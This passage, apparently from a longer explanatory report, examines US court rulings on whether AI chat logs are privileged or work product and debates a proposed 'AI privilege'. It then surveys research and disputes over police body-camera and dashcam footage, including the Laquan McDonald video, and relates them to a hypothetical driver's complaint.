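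Two US legal rules might let her refuse. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit or trial. It is weaker than privilege because an opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. On February 10, 2026, federal judges in New York and Michigan each ruled on whether a litigant could keep AI chats from the other side, and reached opposite results.

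### What Heppner asked Claude

Bradley Heppner was the chairman of GWG Holdings, a financial company that went bankrupt in 2022. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) recounts in *United States v. Heppner* that Heppner used Claude in 2025 to prepare reports on his defence strategy and on what he might argue about the facts and the law. By then, he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. He already had lawyers, but they hadn't asked him to prepare the reports.

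The government got the chats from Heppner's home, not from Anthropic. When the FBI arrested him in November 2025, agents with a warrant searched the home and took documents and devices. His lawyers told prosecutors that about 31 of the documents recorded exchanges with Claude, and claimed privilege over them. Prosecutors agreed not to read them until the judge ruled.

Rakoff found that the documents failed to meet at least two of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege. They weren't communications with a lawyer, because Claude isn't one. They weren't confidential either, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's replies, used them for training, and could disclose personal data in a dispute without a subpoena. Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had gone to Claude for legal advice, but ruled against him on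 that too. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer and recommended seeing one.

Heppner's lawyers said he had made the documents in order to talk to his lawyers, and had later shared the contents with them. But a document that isn't privileged when someone writes it doesn't become privileged when he sends it to a lawyer. Heppner had also typed things his lawyers had told him into Claude. Rakoff thought he gave up the privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, so a chat can remove protection that a client already has.

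The finding on confidentiality is the easiest to attack. Email companies also store their customers' messages and sometimes disclose them, yet people email their lawyers without losing privilege. Rakoff didn't discuss whether Heppner had let Anthropic train on his chats. He relied partly on Judge Stein's reasoning about ChatGPT users in the New York Times case, and that reasoning looks weaker since *Chatrie*. But Heppner's privilege claim would have failed even if he had won this point, because Claude isn't a lawyer.

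Heppner also lost on work-product protection. Rakoff reasoned that the protection exists to shield lawyers' thinking, so it covers what lawyers and their agents prepare, and Heppner had acted on his own. His lawyers conceded that the documents later affected their strategy but didn't reflect it when he wrote them. Rakoff said he disagreed with an earlier decision from the same court that had protected a litigant's messages without requiring a lawyer's direction.

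Because of the search warrant, Heppner also couldn't rely on a rule that protects documents a defendant makes himself while preparing his defence. Under that rule, he doesn't have to hand them over when the two sides exchange evidence before a federal criminal trial. But the rule only limits what prosecutors can request, and the FBI already had Heppner's documents. Prosecutors could therefore read documents they might not have been able to request.

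Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude. In that case, he wrote, Claude might arguably have functioned like a trained professional working as the lawyer's agent. Courts have long treated an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's finances as such an agent.

A jury convicted Heppner after a three-week trial, according to *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Kelly (2026) wrote in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* that Heppner changed lawyers in October 2026, that the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, and that he reportedly planned an appeal. An appeals court may never consider the Claude documents. Law360's *USA v. Heppner* reports that Rakoff suggested in February that they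 could cause problems if prosecutors used them at trial. If prosecutors left them out, the ruling probably didn't affect the verdict.

### Warner and litigants without lawyers

Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco, a fuel pump maker, and was representing herself after her lawyer withdrew. Gilbarco asked for everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the request. Rule 26(b)(3), the federal rule on work product in civil cases, protects what a party or its representative prepares for litigation, so Warner could rely on it without a lawyer.

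Gilbarco argued that she had waived the protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that a litigant waives it by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes an opponent likely to obtain it. He called AI programs "tools, not persons". He also refused the request because Gilbarco had filed it too late and the material had little or no relevance. His discussion of AI is only about a paragraph long, but other judges soon adopted it.

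Patti also let Gilbarco withhold two internal investigation reports from Warner because the company's investigators had prepared them in anticipation of litigation. A police department whose lawyers investigate the driver's complaint could try the same argument.

Much of the disagreement between the two judges is about whether typing into a chatbot is more like writing in a notebook or talking to a stranger. Commentators had compared it to using an online word processor. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged, which is true, but it doesn't normally remove a document's privilege either. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, which defends his ruling, likens a chatbot to a conversation partner in its title. A chatbot does answer back, unlike a notebook, but this matters less for work product than it seems to, because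 Patti's test for waiver would also protect many conversations with real people.

### Which way later judges went

Most later rulings have followed *Warner*. In Colorado, Archie Morgan was representing himself in a discrimination suit against his former employer, V2X. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, held that work-product protection covered his use of AI. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyer. A person without a lawyer is both party and advocate, so that separation cannot arise. She also asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up all privacy, and thought it reasonable to expect some confidentiality from an AI tool even when a company stores the conversation.

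Morgan still had to give V2X the name of any AI tool he had used with its confidential documents, and Dominguez Braswell barred him from putting them into standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Suppose the driver sued and the city gave her the officer's disciplinary file under a similar order. She couldn't ask ChatGPT to find the important pages, but the city's lawyers could probably afford a system that met the order's conditions.

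In a New York state business dispute, the claimants subpoenaed OpenAI directly for the prompts and replies behind John Recchio's court filings, and for any chats that mentioned them. Recchio was representing himself. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the subpoena. Her decision doesn't mention the Stored Communications Act, so the protection recognized in *Morgan* might stop a civil subpoena even if the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation.

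The day before, Texas judge Grant Dorfman had gone further. He read the ChatGPT conversations that a car company, Tate Group, had withheld and ruled that a non-lawyer's chats can be work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The law firm Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* adds that he protected most of them but not all, and made the company identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

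| Case | Did the user have a lawyer? | Who wanted the chats? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal, New York | Yes, but the lawyers didn't direct the chats | Prosecutors, who had seized them | No protection |
| *Warner*, federal, Michigan | No | The company she was suing | Protection |
| *Morgan*, federal, Colorado | No | His former employer, which sought the tool's name | Protection for the chats, but not for the name |
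| *Tate Group*, Texas | Almost certainly, since it is a company | The opposing company | Protection for most chats |
| *Assini*, New York state | No | The claimants, through OpenAI | Protection |

Baker Donelson counted at least eight such opinions in about four months and called *Heppner* the outlier. The firm thinks the results depend more on whether the user is acting as their own advocate than on whether the case is civil or criminal. This explains four of these cases but fits *Tate Group* poorly, because a company generally has to appear in court through a lawyer. The wording of the local rule may matter as much, since Texas defines work product broadly, whereas Rakoff was applying federal precedents that tie it to lawyers. All eight opinions came from trial-level judges, and none binds another court.

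The provider's terms matter more for privilege than for work product. Privilege requires confidentiality, so a policy that permits disclosure can defeat it. Work product protection survives unless the material is likely to reach an opponent, and a rival business can't easily get into someone else's ChatGPT account. A city might argue that its position is different because AI companies reserve the right to give data to the authorities, who are the opponent here. That argument seems weak when the policy requires a warrant for chats, but none of the four protective rulings involved a government opponent.

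Using AI in other parts of a case is riskier. Baker Donelson describes a judge ordering an environmental group to produce the prompts its expert witness used in her analysis. Another judge stopped a woman from keeping ChatGPT open while Delta's lawyers questioned her under oath.

### Altman's "AI privilege"

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats, Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege", saying that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. That September he wrote that OpenAI was pressing policymakers for this protection but would still review the most serious risks, such as threats to someone's life.

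One argument for protecting these chats is that it would help people who can't afford a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A defendant who can't afford to test a bad argument on a lawyer in private may test it on ChatGPT, where prosecutors could later read it. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) notes that people also use chatbots for health concerns and emotional support. They may say less if they expect a court to read their chats.

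Critics object that an AI privilege would hide evidence of crime. Existing privileges have an exception for advice a client seeks in order to commit a crime, but they generally cover confessions to past crimes. In October 2025, prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. They cited his question to ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. A broad AI privilege might have kept that question from a jury.

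A privilege for chatbot conversations could also shield AI companies from suits. Attorney-client privilege survives the client's death, so a similar rule for chatbots would have given OpenAI a much better ground for keeping the Tumbler Ridge killer's chats sealed. It could also have helped OpenAI resist the New York Times's demand for 20 million conversations. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting only users and their families invoke the privilege, but the company proposing it had an obvious interest in a wider version.

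Ira Robbins, a law professor whom Rakoff quotes, makes a more basic objection in his essay *Against an AI Privilege*. Recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", typically with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline, and a chatbot has no licence. A legislature could impose confidentiality duties on the provider, but that would mean regulating AI companies rather than simply extending an old privilege.

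People with complaints against the police have a further reason to be wary of an AI privilege, because it would also keep secret what an officer told ChatGPT after a shooting. In 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed Ricky Allen and then saw a counsellor about it. Allen's family sued and wanted the counsellor's notes. In 1996 the Supreme Court recognised a federal privilege for psychotherapy in their case, *Jaffee v. Redmond*, and the notes stayed secret.

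No legislature appears to have enacted an AI privilege. Federal judges can recognise new privileges, but when the Supreme Court adopted the psychotherapist-patient privilege in *Jaffee*, it relied on all fifty states already having some form of it. Work-product protection for chats that prepare a legal case, with or without a lawyer, would meet much of the need with fewer drawbacks, and several judges already apply it.

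### The driver's transcript and her later chats

The transcript of the stop has almost no claim to protection. ChatGPT made it before any dispute existed, and nobody was seeking legal advice. The same is true of the question about the two beers. She would want the transcript in court anyway, if she still had it.

Her drafts of the complaint are harder to classify. Suppose she had the agent write three versions that evening and chose the angriest. The drafts are work product only if she made them because she expected litigation, and many people complain about an officer without meaning to sue. If she claims she did expect litigation, she also strengthens the city's argument that she shouldn't have deleted the original chat.

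The chat about how to present her case has the best claim to protection. If she sues the city in federal court without a lawyer, *Warner* and *Morgan* suggest that she can withhold it. If she has a lawyer but consults ChatGPT on her own initiative, the text of Rule 26(b)(3) still favours her, though a judge who agrees with Rakoff could order her to produce the chat. She would be safer if her lawyer asked her to do the work, preferably on an account whose terms forbid the provider to train on her chats or disclose them.

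The criminal charge is more dangerous. It would normally go to a state court, which doesn't have to follow *Heppner*, but police with a warrant could take the chat from her phone or get it from OpenAI before she could object. With luck, she might learn of a demand to OpenAI in time to challenge it, as lawyers did for Richard Kim, a former chief executive facing fraud charges in New York. *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, by the court reporter Matthew Russell Lee (2026), says they argued that Kim's chats would reveal what he had discussed with his lawyers, and the judge told OpenAI not to respond to the government until she had ruled.

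The driver should at least start a new conversation to prepare her case. If she continues in the same thread as the transcript, a judge may have to review it and decide which parts the city can see. She must also keep the new chat, because work-product protection lets her withhold it but not destroy it.

The officer could use the same rulings. When the officer asked ChatGPT on the day of the stop how to write it up, that was probably routine police work, so the chat would not be protected. But if the driver complained and the officer then asked how to defend the report in court, the officer might be able to use *Warner* to withhold that chat from the driver.

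## Police body cameras and footage held by the agency it records

The officer's chats could at best give a second-hand account of the stop. If the officer wore a body camera, a small video and audio recorder fixed to the uniform, the police department has a recording that may show whether there was one order or two. The driver's complaint is against the same department, which may also have considerable influence over whether she sees the footage.

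Body cameras are probably the best-studied case of a record held by the agency it may be used against. They spread quickly after August 2014, when a police officer who wasn't wearing one killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, and police and witnesses gave conflicting accounts. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2016, 47% of US police agencies and 80% of the largest ones had at least some cameras. Supporters hoped that officers would behave better on camera and that the footage would settle disputes about misconduct.

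### Effects on force and complaints

The best-known trial of police body cameras took place in Rialto, a California city of about 100,000 people. In *The effect of police body-worn cameras*, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015) randomly assigned each patrol shift for a year to have cameras or not. Farrar was the city's police chief. All 54 frontline officers took part, and on camera shifts they had to record every encounter with the public except those involving sexual assaults on children or police informants.

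Officers used force in 8 incidents during 489 shifts with cameras and in 17 during 499 shifts without them. The rate was about twice as high without cameras, but with only 25 incidents the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, the value that would mean cameras made no difference. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers counted incidents per 1,000 contacts with the public rather than per shift.

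Complaints fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. This drop is hard to attribute to the cameras, because two of the three complaints came from shifts with cameras. Ariel and his co-authors suggest that officers carried better habits from shifts with cameras to shifts without them. The force figures fit that explanation, since the shifts without cameras, about half the year's total, had 17 incidents, well below half of the previous year's 67. They acknowledge that a change in how officers reported force could have produced the same pattern.

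A much larger trial in Washington, D.C., avoided some of these problems by assigning cameras to officers instead of shifts. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, gave cameras to 1,189 officers, left 1,035 without, and followed both groups for at least seven months. Officers mostly kept to their assigned groups, as those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each and the others about 14. The best estimates were that cameras increased use-of-force incidents by 74 and complaints by 57 per 1,000 officers a year, but neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects were also small and statistically insignificant in each of the city's seven police districts.

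*Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies, including these two trials, for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social policy research. On average, complaints were 16.6% lower with cameras, and the confidence interval only just excluded zero. Force was 6.8% lower, but the interval ranged from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. The fall in complaints is hard to interpret. Officers may have treated people better, or people may have dropped false complaints once they knew there was a video. Some people with valid complaints may also have stayed quiet because they didn't want strangers to watch the video.

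Newer research hasn't settled the matter. Jefferys and colleagues pooled 18 US studies of police reforms, ten of them about cameras, and found 11% less force and 18% fewer complaints. Neither result was statistically significant, and the pooled figures include training programmes and other reforms. *Body-worn Cameras*, a page on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site, rates an Australian programme "Negative Effects" for both force and complaints.

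### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that some departments let officers choose when to record. Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce force more where officers have little discretion over recording. In 2016 Ariel and other researchers analysed ten trials and reported that force was 37% lower than in the comparison group when officers followed the recording rules, and 71% higher when officers chose for themselves when to record. The researchers did not randomly assign officers to follow the rules, so the difference may have another cause. For example, an officer facing a sudden fight may both forget the camera and use force.

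Strict rules can't be the whole explanation. Washington required officers to start recording as soon as they received a call, and they nearly always did, yet the trial found no benefit. Washington's police had spent much of the 2000s under a Justice Department agreement on use of force, so there may have been less misconduct left to prevent. Yokum and colleagues considered whether bystanders' phones had already changed officers' behaviour, so that another camera would add little. But the cameras made no detectable difference at night either, when fewer people are filming.

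Officers with and without cameras also responded together to about a third of the calls, so colleagues' cameras still recorded some officers in the comparison group. This overlap could hide an effect of the cameras, although use of force and complaints didn't change in either group when the cameras arrived.

Officers also have little reason to change if nobody acts on the footage. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US research organisation, concludes that cameras can reduce complaints, and possibly force, where a department has strong training, supervision and oversight. In 2017 a body camera recorded the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin pressing his knee into a 14-year-old boy for 15 minutes. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2023 that supervisors had access to the recording and cleared him. In 2020 Chauvin murdered George Floyd by kneeling on his neck.

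### Who uses the footage in court

Prosecutors quickly began using body-camera footage, mainly against members of the public. In early 2016, Merola, Lum and colleagues at George Mason University surveyed a random sample of 1,005 state prosecutors' offices, and 321 replied (*Body Worn Cameras and the Courts*, 2016). Among offices in areas with cameras, 92.6% had used the footage to prosecute a private citizen and 8.3% had used it to prosecute a police officer.

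The researchers warn against comparing these percentages directly, because prosecutors charge far more citizens than officers. Each office also counts once, whether it used footage in one case or a thousand. The percentages therefore can't show that prosecutors ignore footage of police misconduct, but they do show that footage used in court was usually used against citizens. Of the lead prosecutors, 62.7% expected footage to help the prosecution more than the defence.

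It is less clear that cameras increase convictions. The Washington trial found no effect on whether prosecutors pursued an arrest or how the case ended, although the researchers could follow only the original charges. CrimeSolutions rates the Australian programme ineffective at increasing convictions and guilty pleas. In 2026 the American Society of Criminology announced a study of one US jurisdiction, which found that footage significantly affected case outcomes but that the effect varied by offence.

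Footage can also help people who complain about officers. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against the city's police, found that access to footage roughly doubled the chance of deciding a case on its merits, according to ProPublica. In Chicago, Suat Cubukcu and colleagues reported in 2021 that investigators dismissed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and upheld more after officers began wearing cameras. Civil settlements are harder to interpret, partly because footage can strengthen a good claim or defeat a bad one. New York City paid at least $121 million in police misconduct settlements in 2022, the most in five years, but many of those cases would have begun years earlier.

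The driver may find it easier to get the footage as a defendant than as a complainant. Prosecutors have to disclose evidence that favours her, and most states' rules would also give her lawyer a recording of the alleged offence. If prosecutors drop the charge, she would have to sue or ask the department for the footage like any other member of the public.

### Control before anyone asks for a copy

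The officer usually has the first chance to affect the recording, because most cameras need someone to turn them on. Many models also save a short period from before the officer pressed the button. New York's original 2017 policy let officers decide when to start filming, although the public had asked for recordings of whole encounters. A camera can also miss important events while it is running. When New York officers shot Miguel Richards in his bedroom in September 2017, one officer's arm blocked the camera that probably had the clearest view.

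Under the same policy, officers could watch the footage before answering questions about a complaint. Supporters say that memory is unreliable after a stressful event, and that a small mistake can look like a lie. Critics say an officer can fit the story to the video. It would be better for the officer to give a first statement from memory, then watch the video and add a second. The driver had to write her complaint without seeing the video, but the officer may have watched it before reporting two clear orders. If so, the match between the report and the video is weak evidence of what the officer remembered.

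Retention rules for footage work much like those for chats, except that the department sets or applies them. California's guidelines suggest keeping routine footage for at least 60 days, and footage connected to force, an arrest or a complaint for at least two years. Under rules like these, the driver's complaint on the evening of the stop should have protected the recording. If the department had treated the footage as routine, it could have deleted the recording on November 7, more than two weeks before rejecting her complaint.

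If the footage is gone, a defendant may have little remedy in the criminal case. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Youngblood* that losing potentially useful evidence doesn't violate the defendant's right to due process unless the police acted in bad faith.

A department can also prevent an investigation by handing over footage slowly. New York's review board had to ask the police for recordings, and in nearly one in five cases the police said footage didn't exist when it did, according to the board's analysis in early 2020. That May, the board sent 212 requests and got 33 responses. After an officer killed Kawaski Trawick in his Bronx apartment in April 2019, the board waited until January 2021 for the full video. By then, the 18-month deadline for bringing disciplinary charges had passed, and in 2023 a police department judge recommended no discipline for that reason. Chicago's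 oversight agency avoids this problem because it can log in to the video system itself.

Before footage is released, someone may have to watch all of it, blur faces and remove details such as home addresses. In the prosecutors' survey, 59.5% of offices were concerned about redaction, and most of the offices already handling footage had to redact it themselves. In 2015 New York's police asked the television station NY1 for about $36,000 to prepare 190 hours of video. Software that finds and blurs faces has since made such prices harder to defend. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a city can't charge people who request public records for the time its staff spend redacting police video.

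### North Carolina's judges and California's deadline

North Carolina and California give the public very different chances of seeing police footage. The main rules are these.

| | North Carolina | California |
|---|---|---|
| Footage covered | Police recordings in general | Shootings at people, and force that causes death or great bodily injury |
| Starting point | No public release without a judge's order | Release on request, normally within 45 days |
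| Who has to act | Usually the person who wants a copy | The department, if it wants more time |
| Access for the person recorded | May ask to view the footage, but the police can refuse | Must get access if privacy prevents public release |

In California, a police department can delay releasing footage for up to 45 days during an active investigation. It can delay for up to a year if it shows that release would substantially interfere with the investigation, and longer if it meets a higher standard of proof.

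North Carolina leaves the decision to a judge, who has less at stake than the police, but going to court takes time and usually requires a lawyer. A family can ask to watch the footage without getting a copy. They usually watch it at a police station, where ProPublica found that the police could choose which parts to show. In 2021, after deputies in Elizabeth City killed Andrew Brown Jr., his family's lawyers said officials had shown them only 20 seconds of video. The state changed its law later that year. In cases of death or serious injury, once a family asks to see the footage, the police must now ask a judge within three business days to decide what the family can see.

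California's approach is better for deaths and serious injuries, because the department can't keep the footage secret by doing nothing. But the 45-day rule doesn't cover the driver's stop, because nobody fired a gun or hurt her. The department could try to withhold the video as an investigative record. In North Carolina, she would at least have a specific right to ask to view it as someone who appears in it, and she could go to court if the police refused.

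### How often the public sees a killing

ProPublica examined the 101 killings by US police that it could identify from June 2022, which involved 131 agencies in 34 states. It confirmed that body-camera video existed for 79 of the killings. About a year and a half after the killings, the authorities or victims' families had released video of 33 of those 79, or 42%.

Reporters requested the other 46 recordings. In 26 cases the agency refused or didn't respond. In 14 it offered the video for a fee, from $19 in a Georgia county to nearly $16,000 in a Florida one. Six departments handed it over for free. One month is a small sample, but these were deaths, which normally attract more public pressure than a traffic stop, so the release rate for ordinary footage is probably lower.

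Binding rules seem to help get footage released. In 14 of the June deaths, departments released footage because a law or policy required it. Akron, Ohio, published video from eight officers after police shot Jayland Walker 46 times, under a city law that sets a one-week deadline. But a department can disregard a policy it wrote for itself. New York's police promised in 2020 to release video of serious incidents within 30 days. By late 2023, they had released video of 64 out of 380 such incidents and had met the deadline twice.

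Departments sometimes publish only the footage that supports their account. In January 2022, police in Raleigh, North Carolina, killed Daniel Turcios after a traffic accident and released an edited video that presented him as a man on drugs with a knife. A lawyer who works with victims' families said the full video, released after public pressure, showed officers chasing him and shooting him in front of his family.

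### Immigration agents in 2025 and 2026

Under the February 2025 body camera policy of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE, 2025), senior officials and lawyers review footage of a death in custody or a serious injury, and ICE speeds up its release if that is "in the best interests of the agency". Foley (2026) reported in *ICE will release body camera video only when seen in the agency's 'best interests'* that the director can also delay release indefinitely in "specific and compelling circumstances", which the policy doesn't define.

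ICE's acting director, David Venturella, replied that the restrictions protect privacy and investigations and match the rules at other federal agencies, according to ABC News' *ICE says it expects to equip every field officer with body cameras* (2026). He also said the "best interests" clause applies only to quick releases of footage after serious incidents, but that is the footage people most want to see. ICE could have limited its grounds for refusal to privacy and investigations, but the phrase it chose is broad enough to let it withhold footage that would embarrass the agency.

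For much of this period, ICE often had no footage to release. Trump cancelled President Biden's order requiring federal officers to use cameras. In September 2025, ICE officers without cameras killed a man near Chicago, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE implements body worn camera requirement for enforcement activities*. *Lack of body cameras on ICE agents fuels more uncertainty* (Alvarez, Lybrand and Levenson, 2026) reports that immigration agents killed two US citizens in January 2026 and that the homeland security secretary promised to "rapidly" deploy cameras. The ICE officers who killed a builder in Houston and a driver in Maine in July also had no body cameras.

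The day after the Maine shooting, ICE began ordering $30.9 million of equipment. It promised a camera for at least one member of every arrest team, and then for every field officer by the end of August. Yet an ICE officer who shot a delivery driver in Texas in September was not wearing a camera, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *ICE officer who shot Venezuelan man in Texas wasn't wearing a body camera*.

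Cameras don't guarantee that anyone outside the agency will see the footage. Agents of Customs and Border Protection, ICE's sister agency, recorded the killing of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January, but the agency hadn't released the video by August. In October, New York's police published their own footage from an ICE shooting in the Bronx, but it didn't capture the shooting itself. In *NYPD Releases ICE Shooting Bodycam Footage*, Wang (2026) reported growing calls for ICE to release its video.

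A court can sometimes get footage that an agency won't publish. In October 2025 Judge Sara Ellis ordered immigration agents in the Chicago area to wear body cameras during an enforcement campaign. The following month she found, based partly on their footage, that officials' accounts of the force they used weren't credible. An appeals court soon paused the wider restrictions she had imposed, but her findings were already public.

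### Privacy and the people on the recording

The privacy case for withholding footage is strong. Officers enter people's homes, take first accounts from rape victims, and deal with people in mental health crises. The people they film often have no choice, and 90.3% of prosecutors in the George Mason survey said local police didn't have to warn people or get their consent before recording. If police published everything, some victims would have good reason not to call them.

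Privacy is a poor reason to withhold footage when the people whose privacy is at stake want it released. New York police first recorded a shooting on body cameras when officers shot Miguel Richards, who had been standing still in his room with a small folding knife. Within about a week, the department published an edited video that ended when the officers fired, and the police commissioner praised their restraint. When a legal charity sued for the rest of the footage, the department said it had blurred footage to protect Richards and his family. His parents said that nobody had asked them and that they wanted the full video released.

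In 2019, a judge ordered the department to hand over the missing footage. It showed officers roughly turning over and handcuffing Richards, who was wounded, and more than three minutes passing before anyone gave him medical help. Keeping the footage secret had protected the officers far more than Richards. The department's internal investigators had also found that he "posed no immediate threat of danger".

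Blurring can protect a bystander's face or a child in the background, but it does less to protect someone with a distinctive voice or the inside of a home. It can also remove evidence, as when ICE's policy requires staff to hide officers' faces, names and badge numbers in any footage the agency releases, so a viewer may be unable to tell which officer did what. California allows redaction for privacy, but the edited version must still let viewers fully understand what happened.

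Giving access only to the person recorded, or to the family after a death, avoids most of the harm of publication. It also gives a complainant what she needs to challenge an officer's account. But the public can't check what happened. In Topeka, Kansas, police killed Christopher Kelley, who was holding a knife during a mental health crisis. The district attorney said Kelley had charged at officers. His family watched the video under a state law that lets relatives see it, and their lawyer said Kelley was trying to get away. The city refused to publish the video.

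Limited access can also be dangerous when a recording includes several people. A violent husband might ask for footage of the night his wife called the police and learn what she told them. A third party has to decide what he can see, and it shouldn't be the police if the video might also embarrass an officer. The driver's case is much easier because the department could blur her passenger, remove anything private the passenger said, and let her watch the rest.

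### What carries over to AI logs

The closest equivalent to body-camera footage is the log of an AI system that a public body uses itself. If a benefits office uses an agent to process claims, the office may control the record of its own mistake. Its logging settings determine what is recorded, as a camera's on switch does, and an official could read the log before explaining a decision. An ombudsman who has to ask the office for each log could face the same delays as New York's review board, so direct access to the system would be safer.

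The driver's own ChatGPT log differs from the officer's video because the company that stores it usually has no stake in whether the officer behaved well. She can also save a copy while the chat exists, which she can't do with the video. An AI company's position is closer to the police agency's when the company itself is accused, as in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, where OpenAI tried to keep a killer's chats sealed.

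Body camera trials can't show whether AI logs change officials' behaviour. Rialto's officers wore visible cameras and told people they were recording, but an officer at a car window may not know an AI assistant is listening. Even visible cameras had little or no effect on officers' use of force on average, so there is little reason to expect more from a log the officer doesn't know about.

Public release also makes less sense for private chats than for body-camera video, which mainly shows what officials did on duty. A chat log can contain the user's fears, health problems and doubts about her own story. Publishing the driver's log after 45 days would expose her more than the officer. A deadline like that would suit the benefits office's log better, with claimants' details removed and full access for the person whose claim was decided.

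## Dashboard cameras in police cars and private cars

A dashboard camera, or dashcam, films through a vehicle's windscreen. If the officer's car had one, the video may show the officer walking to the driver's window, which a body camera can't show. It would show whether there was one order or two only if the officer's microphone was working. In Chicago, a police dashcam video of one of the best-known killings by an American officer had no sound, and the city kept it from the public for 13 months.

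### The Laquan McDonald video

On October 20, 2014, Chicago police officer Jason Van Dyke shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald 16 times. Police said McDonald had lunged at officers with a knife. Courthouse News reported that a witness told the *Chicago Tribune* McDonald had been trying to turn away.

The department had a dashcam video that contradicted its account. According to ProPublica, a whistleblower told Craig Futterman, a law professor, that the video existed and was being covered up. McDonald's family also knew about it. In April 2015 the city agreed to pay them $5 million, and their lawyers agreed to keep the video private while criminal investigations continued.

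Brandon Smith, a freelance journalist, asked the police for the video that May and sued in August. By then the department had refused 15 requests, including his, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Smith had no budget for a lawsuit, but Illinois law lets people who win public-records cases recover their legal fees from the government, so a lawyer took the case without charging him.

The city argued that releasing the video could interfere with investigations by county prosecutors and federal authorities. Medill's *Chicago police ordered to release video of teen shot 16 times* reports that Judge Franklin Valderrama rejected that argument in November 2015, a day after the state attorney general also sided with Smith. Other agencies' investigations didn't entitle the police department to withhold its own record.

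The city released the video on November 24, and it showed McDonald walking away from the officers when Van Dyke opened fire. Prosecutors had charged Van Dyke with murder a few hours earlier. Officials can have good reasons to hold back a video while investigators interview witnesses, but 13 months is a long time for that. The timing of the charge suggests that prosecutors acted sooner because of the court's deadline.

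In 2018 a jury convicted Van Dyke of second-degree murder and 16 counts of aggravated battery. He served a little over three years. The city's inspector general found that 16 officers had taken part in a cover-up, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Can Turn Off Cameras While Being Questioned About Shootings*. Prosecutors charged three of them, and a judge acquitted all three.

The dispute over records continued after the video came out. In 2016 the attorney general ruled that officers' emails about the killing could be public records even though they were in personal accounts. The driver could try the same argument for the officer's ChatGPT conversation about her stop. Mitchell's *After Court Ruling, Lightfoot Vows Release of Laquan McDonald ‘Cover-Up’ Records* describes how the city withheld thousands of pages about the alleged cover-up because of a court order meant to protect Van Dyke's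 trial. The judge lifted the order after the trial had ended.

### Microphones in glove boxes

Five police vehicles with dashcams were at the scene. Two recorded video and none recorded sound, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chicago police dashcams*. The footage therefore doesn't capture what the officers shouted at McDonald or said to one another afterwards.

DNAinfo (2015) reported that a Chicago police review found 80% of the department's 850 dashcam systems didn't record audio. On any given day, about 12% had problems with video. The New Republic reports that of the 22 police shootings the city's oversight agency sent to prosecutors in one year, only three had video and none had audio.

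The department blamed the missing audio on "operator error or in some cases intentional destruction". DNAinfo (2016) reviewed more than 1,800 maintenance logs and found that officers had left microphones in glove boxes and taken out the batteries. In Van Dyke's car, technicians finished repairing what they called intentional damage 12 days before the shooting, but the system still recorded no sound that night. Some cars had never had microphones, so sabotage can't explain the whole problem, although The Christian Science Monitor read the logs that way. A silent video alone can't show whether a microphone was broken, missing or in the glove box, and reporters could tell only because the technicians kept separate records.

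### Scott v. Harris and its 1,347 viewers

Even a complete video may not settle a dispute. In March 2001 police in Georgia clocked Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone, and he fled. After about six minutes and nine miles, Officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed his car. The crash left Harris paralysed from the neck down. He sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Scott v. Harris*.

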